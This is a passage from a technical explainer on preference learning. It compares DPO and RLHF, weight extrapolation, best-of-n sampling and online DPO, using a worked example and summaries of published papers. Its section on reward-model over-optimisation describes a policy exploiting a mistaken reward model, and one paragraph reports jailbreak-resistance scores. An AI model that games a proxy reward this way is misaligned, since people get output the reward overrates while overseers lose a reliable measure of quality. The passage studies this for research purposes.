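When nine models supplied the responses instead of two, three of the four student models gained more. Gemma2-2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. That supports the explanation, though none of the experiments removed the stylistic differences directly. The original data from many models still worked better. Geng and colleagues used different students, prompts and source models, so it isn't clear which of these differences accounts for the conflicting results.

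Model size can also be a misleading label, because the larger model may be worse on an important quality. Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.6 on tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), compared with 71.1 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. After Tülu-3-8B-SFT learned to prefer the larger model's responses, its own score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so preferring the less resistant model's responses can explain only part of the drop.

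Developers of released models have adopted a variant of the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes responses that no longer improved a model through imitation but became useful again when paired with even worse ones. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which reused the pairs, the chosen reasoning came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected reasoning from Qwen3-0.6B. Because the chosen reasoning came from a 32B model, this is evidence that contrast can help after imitation stops helping, but not that a student can exceed its data.

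DPO initially made Instella's model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. DPO improved the model once the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread the work evenly among those parts.

### Extending the change in a model's weights

DPO changes a model's parameters, or weights, and it is possible to extend that change without any further training. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, call this method ExPO and calculate

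new weights = trained weights + s × (trained weights − starting weights)

where s sets the size of the extra step. If the model was still improving in this direction when training stopped, a small enough step should improve it further.

The four-response example shows a simple version of this when a policy gives thoroughness and clarity one weight each. Setting s to 3 multiplies both weights by 4, which has exactly the same effect as lowering β from 1 to 0.25. The probability of D rises from 1.9% to 93.6%, whether D is worth 5 or 0.

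Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to 12 public models that had already been through DPO or RLHF. It raised every model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, by 0.3 to 4.5 points. In a controlled experiment, a model trained with DPO on 20% of a preference dataset went from 12.9% to 21.3% after ExPO. A model trained on the whole dataset reached 17.3%, or 20.2% with ExPO.

A separate reward model helped to choose s by scoring responses to additional prompts, so the method used some information beyond the original pairs. Extrapolation can also amplify unwanted habits, such as wordiness. For one 20B model, the ordinary win rate rose by 10.1 points but the length-corrected rate rose by only 2.4, which suggests that much of the apparent gain came from longer responses.

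Extrapolation helps only in a direction in which quality was still rising. Extrapolating from a base model through its SFT version made the result worse, and extrapolating between two separately trained models didn't help. All of these results come from the team that proposed ExPO.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, combine the weight changes from several weak pairs instead of extending one. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on pairs from three model families and stored each weight change as a small add-on. All the models that produced the pairs scored lower than Qwen3-8B. The best single add-on raised Qwen3-8B's average on reasoning tests by 4.7 points, and merging all three raised it by 6.8. Training on the combined data did worse than the best single add-on, and training on the datasets one after another left the model worse than before. They interpret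 these results as evidence that different pairs teach complementary skills.

### New ability or ability the student already had

If a student outscores the chosen source on a test with correct answers, it must get some questions right that the source gets wrong, and its responses to those questions are better than the source's. But the tests use new prompts, so they don't show how the student's responses to the training prompts would compare with the best ones in the data.

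The results also show that the student didn't find the best available response to open-ended prompts. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge to compare each response with one from a version of GPT-4. After training on the Qwen pairs, Tülu's length-corrected win rate was 36.1%, so the judge still usually favoured GPT-4's response.

Much of the gain may also come from ability the student already had. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained from the same base model as Tülu, scores 83.7 on GSM8K and 43.0 on MATH. After training on weak pairs, Tülu scored nearly the same, at 83.4 and 42.6, while the Llama model gained only about half a point from weak pairs. These results are consistent with the pairs mainly bringing out what pretraining had already made possible, but they don't prove it, because Meta's later training may have added abilities of its own. The results of Sun and colleagues also weaken this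 interpretation, since their student was already a finished model and still gained several points.

Lee and colleagues tested more directly what the pairs teach. They built pairs from one model's solutions to the same 3,500 problems, in every combination of correct and incorrect final answers. The student's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with every combination, even when the chosen answers were wrong and the rejected ones right. Preferring correct answers worked best, but the student could hardly have learned which answers were right from pairs that consistently preferred the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the gain to differences in the quality of the reasoning. The gain could also come from a general effect of training on mathematical solutions, which would require no new ability.

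## Fitting a reward model first and then searching with it

DPO and RLHF can start from the same preference pairs, but only RLHF adds a search. It first fits a reward model to the pairs, then keeps that model fixed and trains the policy to write responses that the model scores highly.

With a correct reward model in the four-response example, this search ends at the best policies calculated earlier, which write D 1.9% of the time at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.25.

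DPO reaches the same policies as RLHF if the policy itself uses thoroughness and clarity, but it makes D even rarer if the policy keeps a separate entry for each response. In RLHF, even a policy with separate entries writes D by chance about once in 1,000 samples. The reward model gives D a 5, and the update makes D more likely. The reward model generalises from the compared responses to D, and the search uses its scores to train a policy that could not have generalised by itself.

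### Choosing the best of n samples

The simplest way to search with a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The table shows the results for the four-response example with a correct reward model.

| n | Chance that the chosen response is D | Average reward | KL cost by the formula below |
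|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.70 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2.54 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 2.5% | 3.05 | 2.26 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.19 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.26 | 5.91 |

Choosing among samples changes the distribution of responses, so it has a KL divergence from the reference model just as training does. The usual formula is

KL(best-of-n ‖ reference model) ≈ log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's responses that score below a given one. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

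The formula assumes that no two responses tie, and ties make the true divergence smaller than the formula gives. In the example, samples constantly repeat the same few responses, so the true divergence at n = 1,000 is about 4.3.

Best-of-n's distance from the reference model grows only with the logarithm of n, so it stays fairly close even when n is large. But it takes much more computation than a trained policy, since matching the trained policy's 94% would require about 2,700 samples per prompt instead of one.

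### Why the extra stage seems redundant

According to the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, apply this to RLHF. The reward model contains no information about human preferences that wasn't already in the preference pairs. The policy's new responses don't add any either, because the reward model scores them, not people. With unlimited computation, one could even calculate the best policy for a given reward without sampling.

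They also prove that RLHF and DPO have the same set of solutions under ideal conditions. Every policy defines an implicit reward for each response, as DPO's derivation showed. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent these implicit rewards and no others, that training finds the optimum at each stage, and that the policy class contains the policies that fit the pairs best.

The proof holds however little the pairs cover, but although the two methods have the same set of solutions, training may still lead them to different ones. With a separate entry for each response, the pairs don't determine D's reward in the reward model or its probability in DPO, so "D rare" and "D usual" are solutions of both methods.

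### Comparisons between the two routes

The early evidence for RLHF came from summaries of online posts. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) fitted a reward model to people's comparisons and trained a policy on it with PPO. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time. The policy therefore usually beat the demonstrated response, but the paper could not compare it with DPO, which did not yet exist.

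*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) found that PPO did better than DPO in dialogue and programming. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) cites this as a case in which RLHF had a perfect reward signal. A perfect signal is correct even where a model fitted to the pairs might be wrong, so the result doesn't resolve the puzzle. PPO and DPO also differ in their losses, not just in where their responses come from.

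Swamy and colleagues removed both differences. They trained Pythia models with DPO on the pairs from the summarisation task, and fit reward models of the same size to the same pairs, from the same starting point. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. They then ran DPO on these new pairs with the same loss and settings as before. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the win rates against the human-written references, judged by GPT-4o.

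| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on the original pairs, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The online runs used no additional human labels, and they took the smaller model from matching the references to beating them. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, because a second pass over the original pairs helped much less. These win rates don't show that the summaries beat the best one in the data for each post, because each summary was compared with only one reference.

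Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found a similar gap on four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Both the online and offline runs used the loss from IPO, a relative of DPO that trains the difference between two log-probability ratios towards a fixed target. At equal KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally did better, and its best result was higher on every dataset. They tried many settings for the offline runs and hardly tuned the online ones, so the comparison, if anything, favoured offline training.

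One possible reason for the gap was that online training uses more varied responses. Tang and colleagues tested this by training the offline method on the data an online run had generated, in shuffled order, but the gap remained. Larger policies didn't close it either. Generating the offline data with a model close to the one at the start of training did help, a setup that resembles the beginning of an online run.

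They also found that offline policies were better than online ones at identifying the preferred response in a pair but worse at writing responses. The two abilities were only weakly correlated across their experiments. Fitting the pairs more accurately therefore does not reliably make a policy trained with DPO write better responses.

### Whether checking is easier to learn than writing

For many problems, recognising a good solution is easier than producing one, a difference known as the generation–verification gap. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. Judging a route only requires knowing that it should reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one, a policy must know which way to turn at every point.

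They propose that this gap explains RLHF's advantage. If the true reward is simple and neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the first stage can find a good reward model from limited data. The second stage searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs equally well but don't correspond to any simple reward.

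The four-response example illustrates this argument. Suppose the policy has a separate entry for each response, but the reward model must be a weighted sum of thoroughness and clarity. "D rare" and "D usual" both fit the pairs, but only "D usual" is optimal for a reward of that form, so fitting the reward model first rules out "D rare". Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that RLHF finds the same policy as fitting the pairs directly would if only policies that are optimal for the simpler rewards were allowed. This assumes that the policy class can represent all of those policies exactly.

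Several of their measurements fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked about as well for choosing among samples as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them. Separate reward models were also more accurate on new pairs than policies used as reward models. Using a DPO policy's own implicit reward to choose among its samples raised the win rate, though a separate reward model worked better. So a DPO policy can learn things from the pairs that its usual responses don't reflect.

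Two further experiments were designed to remove the gap. With two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, a much smaller gain than for full summaries. In the other experiment, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference. Judging a summary by this measure requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. Online training scored 0.352, slightly below the 0.354 of the DPO policy it started from.

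Both results match the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the pairs cover a larger share of the two-word summaries. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model has no access to the hidden references, so it may be inaccurate, and searching with an inaccurate reward model shouldn't help under any explanation.

If the account is right, the gap should disappear with unlimited data, because the pairs would then determine the right policy directly. Swamy and colleagues found no sign of this at the sizes they tested, with the online runs leading by about 10 to 12 points on both small and large fractions of the dataset. They suggest that determining the policy for summarisation would take far more pairs than the dataset contains.

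### Sensitivity to wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of this explanation. It compares standard reward models with the implicit rewards of DPO policies. One plausible explanation is that the implicit reward is less accurate because the same network must also learn to write good responses.

They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.25, that factor is about 55. If the reference model generates a correct response once in a billion attempts, the trained policy's implicit reward can rank all correct responses above incorrect ones while the policy generates a correct one only about once in 18 million attempts.

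An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles supports the proof. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Razin and colleagues trained a small Pythia model on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the policy's implicit reward identified the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the standard reward model, but the policy itself never wrote a valid route.

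So having to write good responses doesn't necessarily make a policy's implicit reward inaccurate. But the experiment is also an extreme example of what Tang and colleagues observed, because a policy that fits its pairs almost perfectly can be useless at producing good responses. The experiment is compatible with the broader claim that searching with a reward model helps.

Razin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to their being sensitive to individual words. In a standard reward model with fixed internal representations, an update raises the score of any response whose representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. In an implicit reward, the effect also depends on which tokens the responses share, so an update can lower the score of a response that means the same as the chosen one but uses different words.

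They tested this with statements that a model should agree with. They wrote four responses expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, trained standard reward models and implicit rewards on them, and then reworded all eight. Both kinds of reward were perfectly accurate on the original wording. On the new wording, the standard reward models remained perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, which means they almost always scored disagreement above agreement.

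The differences on ordinary chat data were smaller but in the same direction. Across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, standard reward models were better than implicit rewards at evaluating paraphrased and translated responses. But when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code, implicit rewards did as well or better.

Wording matters for D because a better response often contains tokens that the compared responses lack. If D expresses the qualities of C in new words, a standard reward model may still detect those qualities, while DPO may make D less likely. Searching with the reward model can then lead the policy to D.

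### When the reward model or the policy is too weak

Neither route is always better. Shi and colleagues work out how the two compare, given unlimited pairs and perfect training, when one of the models can't represent what it needs to. The table scores the results by the KL-penalised objective under the true reward.

| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Both routes find the best policy |
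| Adequate | Too weak | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| Too weak | Adequate | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| Too weak | Too weak | Either can win, but they tie if both can represent the same rewards |

Suppose the reward model in the four-response example can use only thoroughness, and every pair appears equally often. B usually beats A, which suggests thoroughness is bad, but C beats B just as often, which suggests it is good. The evidence cancels out, so the best weight is zero. The reward model then gives every response the same reward, and RLHF keeps the reference policy, whose average reward is 1.70. A DPO policy that uses both features reaches 4.87 at β = 0.25.

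Now suppose that the reward model is correct but the policy can respond only to thoroughness. DPO's evidence cancels in the same way, so its policy stays at 1.70. The search can favor the most thorough response because that response has the highest reward, and it doesn't have to fit the pairs. At β = 0.25, the best policy with this restriction produces D more than 99% of the time.

This last result depends on perfect training. Raising the weight on thoroughness slightly above zero mostly makes A more likely, which lowers the average reward. An algorithm that improves the policy in small steps would therefore move away from thoroughness and never reach D.

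Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too weak in practice, because it has more to learn. A reward model needs only the value of the finished response. A policy must value each token by everything that could follow it:

value of a token = β × log(average of exp(value of the next token / β))

The average is over what the reference model would write next, and the value of the last token is the reward of the whole response. Suppose a token leads to a response with reward 5 one time in ten and reward 0 otherwise. At β = 1, its value is log(0.9 + 0.1 × e⁵), or about 2.76. The reward model only has to learn the rewards 0 and 5, but the policy has to learn 2.76, which also depends on how likely the reference model is to write each response.

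DPO can need more data than fitting a reward model first. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a suitable method can learn the reward with an error of roughly k × log(d)/n, while the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order d/n. The values DPO must learn involve all d features, so it can't take advantage of the reward depending on only k of them.

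The difference may be modest in practice. The paper cites a finding that useful reward models rely on about 4% to 8% of the available features. With 4,096 features, the two expressions then differ by a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.9, ignoring constants that the theory doesn't specify. The method with the better rate is also hard to compute, and the error of a practical alternative shrinks only with the square root of n.

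Shi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, agree with the theory. Freezing half of the policy's layers made RLHF better than an online version of DPO, and replacing an accurate reward model with a weak one reversed the order. The separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, and its lead grew when there were fewer training pairs. A weak reward model may also explain why Rafailov and colleagues originally found that DPO beat PPO. Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model in that comparison was small and had little training.

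### How these explanations fit with coverage

Song and colleagues had attributed the gap to coverage. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap, since HyPO's added penalty didn't bring DPO level with PPO. In their experiments, the online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation, and the gap remained.

The coverage theorems are consistent with the equivalence proof, which applies only when the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can represent the same rewards. Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's output is bounded, whereas DPO's implicit reward is unbounded, so the two can't represent the same rewards. When they can and coverage is poor, both methods can reach the same solutions, some good and some bad.

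Coverage determines how many solutions fit the preference pairs. The simplicity of the reward, shared features and sensitivity to wording all affect which of those solutions training selects. The three explanations of RLHF's advantage are therefore compatible, but none of the experiments measures how much each contributes.

### Offline training that holds up

Some recent agents do well without an online stage. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to answer difficult questions by searching the web. They used SFT on 33,000 recorded attempts by other models, then DPO on 21,000 pairs. The table compares this agent with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size that went through online reinforcement learning.

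| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three of the six tests, which is good evidence that offline training can produce a competitive agent. Offline training is also much cheaper. In a trial by Zhou and colleagues, just 50 steps of online training cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

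OffSeeker's result is weaker evidence that offline training is as good as online training, because the agents learned from different data. Most of OffSeeker's performance came from SFT, and DPO added only 1.0 to 3.9 points. Online training has sometimes added far more. Reinforcement learning raised the Chinese BrowseComp score of WebSailor-v2, a larger agent, from 28.3 to 44.1, but DeepDive-9B's score fell slightly, from 15.7 to 15.1.

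OffSeeker's pairs also came from the agent itself. After SFT, the agent made several attempts at each task, another language model graded them, and the best and worst attempts formed the pairs. Tang and colleagues found that offline data works best when it comes from the model at the start of preference training, as these pairs did. The grading also supplied new judgments of the agent's own responses, whereas a reward model fitted to older pairs can only predict them.

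### When the search outruns the reward model

So far the reward model's prediction for D has been correct. But if too much thoroughness does harm, D is worth 0 while the reward model still predicts 5. Lowering β then has two effects.

| β | KL divergence from reference model | Probability of D | Predicted average reward | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.1% | 1.70 | 1.70 |
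| 1 | 0.36 | 1.9% | 2.40 | 2.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 5.5% | 2.70 | 2.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 18% | 3.17 | 2.27 |
| 0.35 | 3.86 | 58% | 4.12 | 1.22 |
| 0.25 | 6.32 | 94% | 4.87 | 0.19 |

A gentle search mostly moves probability from A to C, which the pairs support, and the true reward rises. As the search gets stronger, it shifts more probability to D, and the true reward falls while the predicted reward keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

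Best-of-n sampling fails in the same way. With the mistaken reward model, the average true reward of the chosen response is 2.92 at n = 25, close to C's reward of 3, because the samples nearly always include C and seldom include D. At n = 1,000 the average falls to 1.10, because the samples include D much more often and the mistaken model overrates it. With a correct reward model, the extra samples would make it more likely that the best response is chosen.

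Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments at every stage of training would have been expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. Its labels trained smaller proxy reward models, and the researchers searched with these while tracking the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

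best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − γ × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − γ × log d)

Here α describes how quickly the search improves quality at first, and γ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Their values differ between the two methods and between reward models. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Peaks were generally higher with larger proxy models and more training data. The gold model only imitates human judgment, so the curves show the proxy's errors relative to the gold model.

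Tang and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with preferences instead of scores. As the KL divergence increased, the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent, measured by a gold preference model, went up and then down. This happened in both online and offline training, but online training reached a higher peak. DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they can still overfit a finite set of pairs.

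More recent results suggest two ways a reward model can mislead a search. Razin and colleagues found in 2025 that even standard reward models became less accurate on chat responses after these were paraphrased or translated, so a policy may cause errors just by changing its wording. The reward can also leave out a quality that matters on other tasks, which may be why training on chat alone made Lanchantin and colleagues' model worse at mathematics.

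Many comparisons don't search far enough to reveal a decline. Swamy and colleagues tested best-of-n only up to n = 25, a KL divergence of at most about 2.3. Gains in that range are evidence that the reward model ranks fairly ordinary responses well. Finding a response as rare as D requires searching much further, among responses where the reward model's scores have the least evidence behind them.

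The predicted reward keeps rising past the peak, so it doesn't show when to stop the search. Held-out pairs from the original data don't help either, just as they didn't reveal the feeding robot's error. Stopping at the right moment requires an independent judgment of the policy's current responses.

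## Collecting new comparisons during training

A fixed reward model keeps overrating D no matter how often the policy writes it, but a judge who sees D can correct the mistake. If D is worth 5, the judge prefers it to C 88% of the time. If too much thoroughness does harm and D is worth 0, the judge prefers it only 5% of the time. A few such comparisons can distinguish the two cases, which no number of comparisons among A, B and C could do.

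In online preference training, the current policy proposes responses, a judge compares them, and the policy trains on the new labels before proposing more. The winner of one round can be better than every response in the earlier data, but it then becomes part of the data. For online training, "better than the best in the data" therefore has to mean better than anything the judge had seen before that round. Xie and colleagues suggest that this loop could use the generation–verification gap to take a model gradually past human ability.

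### A backflip nobody demonstrated

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built such a loop for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. In one example, they trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. A person can't easily steer the robot's joints through a backflip, and it is unclear how to write a formula that rewards one.

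Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy controlled the robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicted.
2. The system took pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the robot's recent behaviour. A person chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. The reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far with the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusted for a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

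Hopper learned to perform a series of backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The early clips can't have contained a complete backflip, so people could only favour movements that came closer to one. As Hopper improved, they had better clips to compare.

The team also tested the method on standard tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the learner. Between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough to learn most of them, although people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. On some tasks, the human comparisons produced better results than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people may favour useful intermediate steps that the true reward ignores. They report that collecting feedback during training stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

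The learner must be able to represent what the judge sees. *Preference Transformer* (2023) trained the simulated robot Hopper to do two backflips in each jump, using 300 comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed, because a single moment doesn't show how many rotations came before it.

### Online DPO step by step

Online DPO uses the same loop without a separate reward model. As Xie and colleagues describe it, each round has four steps:

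1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A judge, either a person or another language model, labels one as better.
3. The labelled pair joins the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Training on the DPO loss over these pairs produces the next policy.

A variant called iterative DPO collects a large batch of pairs in each round and runs fewer rounds.

The four-response example shows how the rounds build on one another. Suppose β is 1, D is worth 5, and the latest policy becomes the reference model at the start of each round, as in some of the runs by Lanchantin and colleagues. Suppose also that each round uses only its own pairs and has enough of them to fit the differences in reward exactly. Each round then multiplies every response's probability by exp(reward) and rescales, so after k rounds

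probability of y = original reference probability of y × exp(k × reward of y) / Z

| Round | Probability of D at the start | Pairs that include D | Average reward after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.40 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 3.17 |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 4.28 |
| 4 | 65% | 88% | 4.87 |

After four rounds, the final policy writes D 94% of the time, exactly as it would after a single round at β = 0.25, but the judge has now compared D with other responses many times. If D were worth 0, the same four rounds would produce a policy that almost never writes D and has an average reward of 2.97.

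Online comparisons can also correct a wrong guess. A policy with shared features might write D 94% of the time after training on only A, B and C. In the next round, about 12% of its pairs would compare D with another response, usually C. If D is worth 0, the judge would choose C over D 95% of the time. A policy that also has a feature for thoroughness above 1 could then learn a negative weight for that feature, and the average reward would rise from 0.19 to 2.97. A policy without the feature could not fit the new labels, however many it received.

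### Whether comparisons are weaker than scores

A score contains more information than a comparison. Scores of 3 for response C and 5 for response D show which is better and by how much, but a single preference for D doesn't show the size of the difference. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from comparisons instead of scores takes extra judgments but no extra responses from the policy.

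They convert comparisons into approximate scores, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then use. Their procedure starts with a set of possible reward functions and a baseline response. Whenever the algorithm needs a reward for a new response, the procedure works as follows:

1. It calculates how much the remaining reward functions disagree about the difference in reward between the new response and the baseline.
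2. If they nearly agree, it returns that difference without involving the judge.
3. Otherwise, the judge compares the two responses many times. The procedure converts the share of wins into a difference in reward, returns it, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit the results.

Suppose the baseline is A and every reward function in the set is a weighted sum of thoroughness and clarity. Comparing B and C with A determines both weights, so all the functions that fit the results put D 4 above A. The algorithm receives this value although nobody has compared D with anything. The procedure sends D to the judge only if the functions that fit the earlier comparisons disagree about its value, as they would if some functions in the set also penalised thoroughness above 1.

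The theorem concerns an algorithm that comes within ε of the best policy after a certain number of samples, even when every reward is wrong by up to g. With the procedure, the algorithm needs no more samples than before. The number of comparisons is at most about

d² / (α² × g²)

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d measures how complicated the possible reward functions are. For weighted sums, it is roughly the number of features. The number α is the smallest slope of the curve that converts differences in reward into preference rates. The judge's workload thus depends on how hard the reward is to learn, not on how long the policy trains.

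The theorem assumes that the set of reward functions contains the true one. If D is worth 0 but no function in the set penalises excess thoroughness, the procedure returns the wrong value for D with full confidence. The theorem also assumes that the judge's choices follow a known curve whose slope never falls to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that without this second assumption, the best policy can be impossible to identify. For example, a judge who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of D, B and A, not whether always writing B is better than writing A half the time and D the other half.

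When the slope is small, estimating a difference takes more comparisons. The judge prefers D to A 98% of the time, and estimating their difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 5,700 comparisons. The judge prefers D to C 88% of the time, and estimating that difference equally precisely takes about 950. An exact score would provide the same information in one step.

Wang and colleagues also compare their approach with fitting a complete reward model first, which requires finding the right responses to compare in advance. They argue that without good existing data, this search is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. Their procedure leaves the search to the reinforcement learning algorithm, so its results are limited by how well that algorithm finds unfamiliar responses.

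### How fresh the responses must be

Lanchantin and colleagues, who found the large gap between offline and online DPO described earlier, also tested settings in between. In their semi-online runs, the model that wrote the responses received the latest weights only once every few training steps. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, judged by GPT-4o.

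| Training | NuminaMath | AMC23 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 28.8 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 39.3 | 35.1 | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 39.4 | 31.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | not reported | not reported | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 39.6 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 38.8 | 33.6 | 54.3 |

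An update every 100 steps was enough on NuminaMath, as on Math500. The AMC23 results have standard errors of about 5 points, so the differences among the methods with fresher data could be noise. Open-ended instructions seem to need more frequent updates. Updating every 100 steps made training too unstable, and updating every 10 steps scored well below fully online training on Arena-Hard but almost as high on AlpacaEval.

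GRPO beat online DPO on Arena-Hard but lost to it on AlpacaEval. Training on every combination of correct and incorrect responses, instead of one pair per problem, made no substantial difference. These results fit the theoretical claim that comparisons can replace scores. But the experiments didn't test whether human comparisons can, because the researchers made the pairs by converting scores into preferences.

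For open-ended instructions, a fixed reward model labeled new responses from the current policy. The mathematics experiments used an automatic check instead, so their results are better evidence of what happens when each new response is judged reliably.

### When the better response never appears

A judge can't prefer a response that the policy never writes. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip any math problem for which all the sampled answers were wrong, because they had no correct answer to pair with a wrong one. Proposition 2.1 of Xie and colleagues shows how long online DPO can stay stuck for this reason.

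Their proof uses two responses. The good one has a reward of 1 and the ordinary one has a reward of ½. The reference model writes the good one with probability

p = exp(−1/(8β))

At β = 0.01, p is about 1 in 268,000. In most rounds, the policy writes the ordinary response twice. Such a pair contains no information, because the DPO loss is the same for every policy when the chosen and rejected responses are identical. Training can then return the reference model, so the next round starts from the same place.

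A pair includes the good response with probability about 2p, so there is at least a one-in-four chance that this response appears in none of the first ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 260 at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. Throughout these rounds, the policy scores at least ⅛ below the best policy on the KL-penalised objective. At β = 0.01, the gap is about 0.375, because always writing the good response would score 1 minus a penalty of 0.125, while the reference model scores about 0.5.

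The proof uses a rarer response as β falls, so the result doesn't mean that lowering β makes a given response harder to find. D has a starting probability of 0.001 at any β, so about one in 500 pairs from the reference model would include it. A low β makes it worthwhile to switch to extremely rare responses, which take correspondingly long to appear by chance. Xie and colleagues note that RLHF with PPO can fail in the same way, even though it also samples from the current policy.

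Training can also lengthen the wait for D to appear. Suppose the policy keeps a separate entry for each response, and online DPO at β = 0.25 fits many pairs of A, B and C before D appears. As C becomes more likely, D's probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11,000, and only about one pair in 5,600 would include D. In a related result, Lanchantin and colleagues found that the randomness of a model's next-token choices fell sharply during online training on mathematics. They tried adding a reward for randomness but found it difficult to keep the randomness stable.

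The result applies when the observed responses give no evidence that the better one is good. A policy with shared features might predict that D is good, and the judge could then confirm or correct the prediction.

### A bonus for unfamiliar responses

Xie and colleagues propose a remedy called exploratory preference optimisation (XPO). In each round, the current policy writes one response and the original reference model writes the other. Training then minimises

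DPO loss on all pairs + w × sum of log π(y_ref)

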